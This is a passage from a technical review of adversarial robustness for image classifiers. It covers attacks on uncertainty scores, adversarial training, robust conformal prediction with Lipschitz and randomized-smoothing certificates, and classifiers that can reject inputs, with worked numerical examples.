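Ledda and colleagues tested the first kind of attack on 600 CIFAR-10 images, which were familiar to the networks, and 900 unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images. Without an attack, dropout, ensembles and DUQ all separated the two groups reasonably well. As the perturbations of the unfamiliar images grew, the dropout and ensemble scores began to rank familiar images as more uncertain than unfamiliar ones, so the familiar images would be rejected first. DUQ's ranking also deteriorated quickly. Its score is the distance to the nearest class centre,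 so an attack that moves an image towards the centre of a wrong class also lowers the image's uncertainty.

Ensembles were the least robust method in Ledda and colleagues' study, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found them more robust than single networks. Ledda and colleagues measured how far uncertainty fell under perturbations of up to 8/255 (0.031). Galil and El-Yaniv instead measured the ranking of errors under much smaller perturbations, and the ensemble's advantage had mostly disappeared at 0.005.

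### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training attacks each training image and teaches the network to classify the result correctly. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an EfficientNet-B0 trained with AdvProp, a version of this method designed to improve ordinary accuracy, and concluded that it gave no significant protection. In their results, however, AdvProp did better at a very small perturbation size of 0.0005, with an AURC of 0.145 against 0.292 without it. At 0.005, AdvProp was slightly worse, at 0.570 against 0.553.

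Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from 23 published networks that had been adversarially trained. For each image, they searched for the lowest and highest entropy that a perturbation could produce. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 for the networks they could test reliably. The maximum possible entropy with ten classes is 2.30. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the gap ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a maximum of 6.91. The experiment included no networks without adversarial training, so it does not show how much wider the gap would be for them.

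The paper also offers a theoretical reason why adversarial training should help. Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of the first is z, and an attacker can move the network's prediction by β in either direction. The prediction that minimises the loss under attack is then

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network predicts 0.74, which is below the true probability, but an attacker can raise the prediction to 0.94, which is above it. In this model, an attacker can push the prediction above the true probability for every positive β and every z strictly between 1/2 and 1. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an underconfident network is harder to make overconfident, but the theorem shows only that the network is less confident before the attack, not that an attacker has less room to move the prediction.

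The networks also differed greatly at detecting unfamiliar images. When CIFAR-100 images were attacked, one network's AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.348, well below chance, while another's fell only from 0.830 to 0.676. Both networks classified about 65% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robust classification does not guarantee that a network's uncertainty scores are also robust.

The network with the smallest entropy gap, 0.15, may not be robust at all. Ledda and colleagues mark its result as unreliable because the attacks follow the network's gradients, which its design is known to make misleading. A certificate would avoid this problem because it does not depend on how good the attack is.

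### Label sets that contain the truth

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of labels instead of a number. It starts with a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly, such as one minus the softmax probability of y. The engineer computes this score for the correct labels of n held-out inputs and chooses an acceptable failure rate α. The threshold q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these n scores. For a new input x, the system outputs every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

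With n = 99 and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. So with a probability of at least 90%, that score is at most q and the set contains the correct label. This probability is called the coverage of the label sets, which is different from the share of inputs that a rejecting system accepts. Like the guarantee for selective risk, this guarantee works for any score but holds only on average over inputs.

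An attacker breaks the assumption that new inputs come from the same source. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) note in *Robust Conformal Prediction With a Single Binary Certificate* that small perturbations can then reduce coverage drastically.

A Lipschitz score restores the guarantee. Let L_n be the constant of the network, which turns inputs into logits, and let L_s be the constant of the function that turns logits into scores. A perturbation of size ε can raise the score of the correct label by at most L_n · L_s · ε. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, by Massena, Andéol and colleagues, therefore includes every label with

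s(x′, y) − L_n · L_s · ε ≤ q

where x′ is the image the system receives. If the correct label was in the ordinary set for the original image, it is in the larger set for the perturbed one, so coverage is still at least 1 − α. Subtracting a constant from every score is the same as adding it to the threshold, so the method takes almost no extra time.

The method uses a 1-Lipschitz network and the score

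s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((z_y(x) − b)/T)

where z_y is the logit of label y, b is an offset and T is a temperature. This gives L_n = 1 and L_s = 1/(4T). With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the shift is 0.05. Suppose q = 0.70 and the scores are 0.20 for cat, 0.72 for dog and 0.98 for bird. The ordinary set contains only cat, while the robust set contains cat and dog.

The sigmoid gives slightly larger ordinary sets than the softmax but smaller robust sets. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, robust sets averaged 1.72 labels with the sigmoid and 2.38 with the softmax.

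### ImageNet and the value of 111 labels

On ImageNet, with ε = 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, the Lipschitz method's prediction sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels and contained the correct label for 97.4% of images. The method took 0.012 seconds per image. Massena and colleagues compared it with CAS, which averages scores over randomly perturbed copies of each image. CAS took 7.9 seconds per image and returned all 1,000 labels every time, which guarantees coverage but rules out no labels. The two methods used different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the certificate.

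A set of 111 labels is hardly an answer. ImageNet has about 120 classes for dog breeds, so a set of this size might establish little more than that the image shows a dog. It does rule out the other 889 labels, which could help a person or a second model that only has to choose among the rest.

The average set size also doesn't show how many images a system could accept. A natural rule is to accept a prediction only when the set contains a single label. If 20% of images had such sets and the others averaged 138 labels, the overall average would still be 111. Coverage of 97.4% would not mean that 97.4% of accepted predictions were correct. In the worst case, all the missed labels would be in the one-label sets, and 2.6/20, or 13%, of accepted predictions would be wrong. With the guaranteed coverage of 90%, up to 50% could be wrong. An engineer who wants to limit selective risk should therefore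 choose the largest acceptable set size on held-out data, as with any other rejection threshold.

The protected distance is also very short. An image moves by 0.02 if one colour value of one pixel changes by five display steps, or if every value of a 224×224 image changes by 0.00005, the smallest attack in Galil and El-Yaniv's table.

### Auditing ordinary sets under attack

Instead of enlarging the sets, an engineer can keep the ordinary ones and calculate how much coverage an attack could cost. If the correct label satisfies

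s(x, y) + L_n · L_s · ε ≤ q

then no perturbation up to ε can remove it from the set. Massena and colleagues count how often this happens on a second held-out set of m images. They then apply the same kind of binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for selective risk.

For example, suppose m = 5,000 and the correct label is safe for 88% of the images. If the audit may fail with a probability of at most 0.0001, guaranteed coverage under attack is about 85%. The same audit covers every ε at once. Guaranteed coverage can only fall as ε grows, so it is enough to check m − 1 values and allow an error of 1/m between them. (The main theorem omits this 1/m, which appears in the appendix, but with 5,000 images it is only 0.02 percentage points.)

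The Lipschitz bound also limits the damage an attacker can do by tampering with the held-out images used to set the threshold. In a test on CIFAR-10, allowing for changes of up to 0.25 to any 50 of the 4,750 held-out images increased the average prediction set only from 2.07 to 2.19 labels.

### Smoothing a score with random noise

Randomised smoothing produces a Lipschitz score from any network, even one whose own constant is enormous. Take a score s between 0 and 1, and let s̄(x) be its average over copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value. Nearby inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their averages are close. More precisely, the transformed score

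Φ⁻¹(s̄(x))

has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.

To see why, write z for a vector of standard normal noise. The gradient of the average is

∇s̄(x) = E[s(x + σz) · z] / σ

When the average is p, its slope in a given direction is greatest if s equals 1 on the noisy copies furthest in that direction and 0 on the rest. This maximum slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule, the maximum slope of Φ⁻¹ applied to the average is 1/σ.

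A smoothed uncertainty score of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1 have transformed values of −1.64 and −1.28. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25 times the difference between them, or 0.091. For the same score and threshold, the best certificate for the prototype classifier had a radius of 0.019.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.25, it typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 14. A network not trained on such noise may misclassify many of the noisy copies, so engineers usually train it on noisy images or first remove the noise with a second network. A larger σ lowers the constant but hides more of the image.

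A computer also cannot calculate the average exactly. It has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability. The standard certificate for labels, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, shows the effect. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the most common class, and p_B the share for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier, which outputs the most common class, cannot change its answer within

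R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

In practice, engineers compute a lower confidence limit for p_A and use one minus that limit for p_B. Suppose the certificate may fail with probability 0.001. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the limit for p_A is 0.993 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.62, the largest possible with that many copies. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation and raises the largest possible radius by about half, to 0.95.

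### Smoothing combined with rejection

In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) added rejection to randomized smoothing certificates and derived two radii. Within the first, the system keeps the same label and stays confident. Within the second, it either keeps the label or becomes uncertain, so an attacker cannot obtain a confident prediction of another class.

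A simplified version counts "reject" as one more outcome in the vote. Suppose that at σ = 0.25 the network confidently predicts cat for 80% of noisy copies and dog for 4%, and rejects the other 16%. The first radius requires cat to beat both dog and "reject", and the formula gives 0.23. The second requires cat to beat only dog, which gives 0.32.

Whether rejection increases the protected distance depends on how the network would otherwise have labeled the rejected copies. If it would have labeled half of them cat and half dog, the ordinary radius would be 0.29, so rejection increases the distance to a confident error by about 10%. If it would have labeled them all cat, the ordinary radius would be 0.44, and rejection would reduce the distance. On CIFAR-10, Däubener and colleagues found that their second radius was up to 20.93% larger than the radius without rejection, with no retraining.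 Like all smoothing certificates, theirs can fail with a small probability for each input.

### The cost of each certificate

Smoothing can also produce robust label sets. Gendler and colleagues introduced this in 2022, using the transformed average as the score and shifting it by ε/σ. They did not correct for the error in estimating the average from samples. Later methods added this correction, which made the sets larger.

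Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method checks whether each noisy copy's score passes a fixed threshold. It then has to estimate only the probability of passing, for which exact binomial confidence limits are tighter than limits for a general average. It therefore produces smaller sets than CAS from fewer noisy copies. It also works with other smoothing certificates, including one for the sum of absolute changes instead of the Euclidean norm.

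Massena and colleagues tested three kinds of certificate on the same 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.03 and a coverage target of 90%. One of them, CROWN, works through the network layer by layer to calculate bounds on the logits for inputs near each image.

| Certificate | Average set | Coverage | Time per run | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 1.89 labels | 92.8% | 10 seconds | certain, given the bound |
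| Smoothing (CAS), 1,024 copies | 2.30 labels | 94.6% | 2,615 seconds | allows for sampling error |
| CROWN | none | none | ran out of memory | certain |

The last column concerns the limit on how far an attack can move a score. Coverage itself is a statistical guarantee in every case.

The Lipschitz bound was faster and tighter here, but the test favoured it because the network was designed for Lipschitz bounds and Massena and colleagues did not tune the noise level for CAS. Smoothing's main advantage is that it works with networks whose Lipschitz constant is unknown or huge. A 1-Lipschitz network has to be trained as one, which took about 10% longer than ordinary training in one of the team's comparisons. Its certificates also cover only Euclidean perturbations.

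Däubener and colleagues wrote in 2024 that networks with deterministic certificates were less accurate than those with smoothing certificates. The 1-Lipschitz networks published since then are considerably more accurate than earlier ones, so that comparison may be out of date.

### Classifiers with a reject class

A classifier can also learn to reject through one or more extra "reject" outputs. A verifier then tries to prove that, for every perturbation up to ε, either the correct class or a reject class has the largest logit.

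*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* explains why several reject classes can be better than one. Suppose perturbations can move a single feature h anywhere between −1 and 1. The logits are 0.5 for cat, 2h for dog and −2h for bird, and the unperturbed image is a cat with h = 0. A single reject class with logit ah + b would have to exceed 2 at both h = 1 and h = −1, so b must be greater than 2. It would then also beat cat at h = 0, and the system would reject the unperturbed image. With two reject classes, whose logits are 3h and −3h, cat wins near h = 0 and one of the reject classes wins wherever dog or bird would otherwise beat cat.

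A network with one extra layer and a single reject class can represent the same decisions, but the extra layer loosens the verifier's bounds. In a small example in the paper, a simple verifier failed to certify 21 points for the deeper network.

Other methods rely on training and attacks, without a proof of robustness. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) starts with an adversarially trained classifier that rejects all inputs close to the decision boundary. It then trains a classifier and its rejection region together, which gives better accuracy and robustness than the fixed boundary rule.

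*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between performance on ordinary inputs and robustness, no matter which algorithm selects the inputs to reject.

### What rejection can add to robustness

Tramèr proved that a system that withstands ε with rejection can be turned into a classifier that withstands ε/2 without it, and that the converse also holds. For the converse, the new system uses a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, and rejects an input if any point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacker moves a correctly classified image by at most ε and the system accepts the result, the midpoint between the two images is within ε/2 of both. The midpoint has the same label as the original because the classifier is robust, and the same label as the altered image because the system accepted it, so the accepted label is correct.

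The same relationship appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect d errors in a message can correct d/2 of them.

Checking every point within ε/2 is usually infeasible, so the system can instead accept an input only if its label has a certificate at ε/2. GloRo builds this rule into a network. With this rule, the LipNeXt network trained with generated images would accept and correctly label 81.7% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images, its certified accuracy at 36/255. For those images, no perturbation up to 72/255 could make it accept a wrong label. However, it would reject every image without a certificate, including some that it classifies correctly.

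Tramèr's result gives a simple check on claims about rejection. When he wrote, the best classifiers were about 79% accurate on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of 4/255 in the maximum norm, so 90% would have been a breakthrough. A claim of 90% at 8/255 with rejection implies 90% at 4/255 without it, and so the same breakthrough, although it may look more modest.

Tramèr argues that the implied classifier's existence is surprising even if it is far too slow to build, because the conversion needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power.

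The history of these detectors supports his suspicion. Ledda and colleagues describe a system based on dropout that detected 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images while rejecting only 1% of ordinary ones. An attack designed to both change the label and lower the uncertainty score then succeeded 98% of the time, although it needed larger perturbations. Certified results, by contrast, agree with the theorem. Tramèr found that the provable error rate of one certified detector was within 3 percentage points of the rate obtained by converting the best certified classifier of the time into a detector.

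The factor of two applies only to perturbed versions of inputs that the system classifies correctly. It does not limit how well rejection can catch unfamiliar inputs or a classifier's ordinary mistakes.
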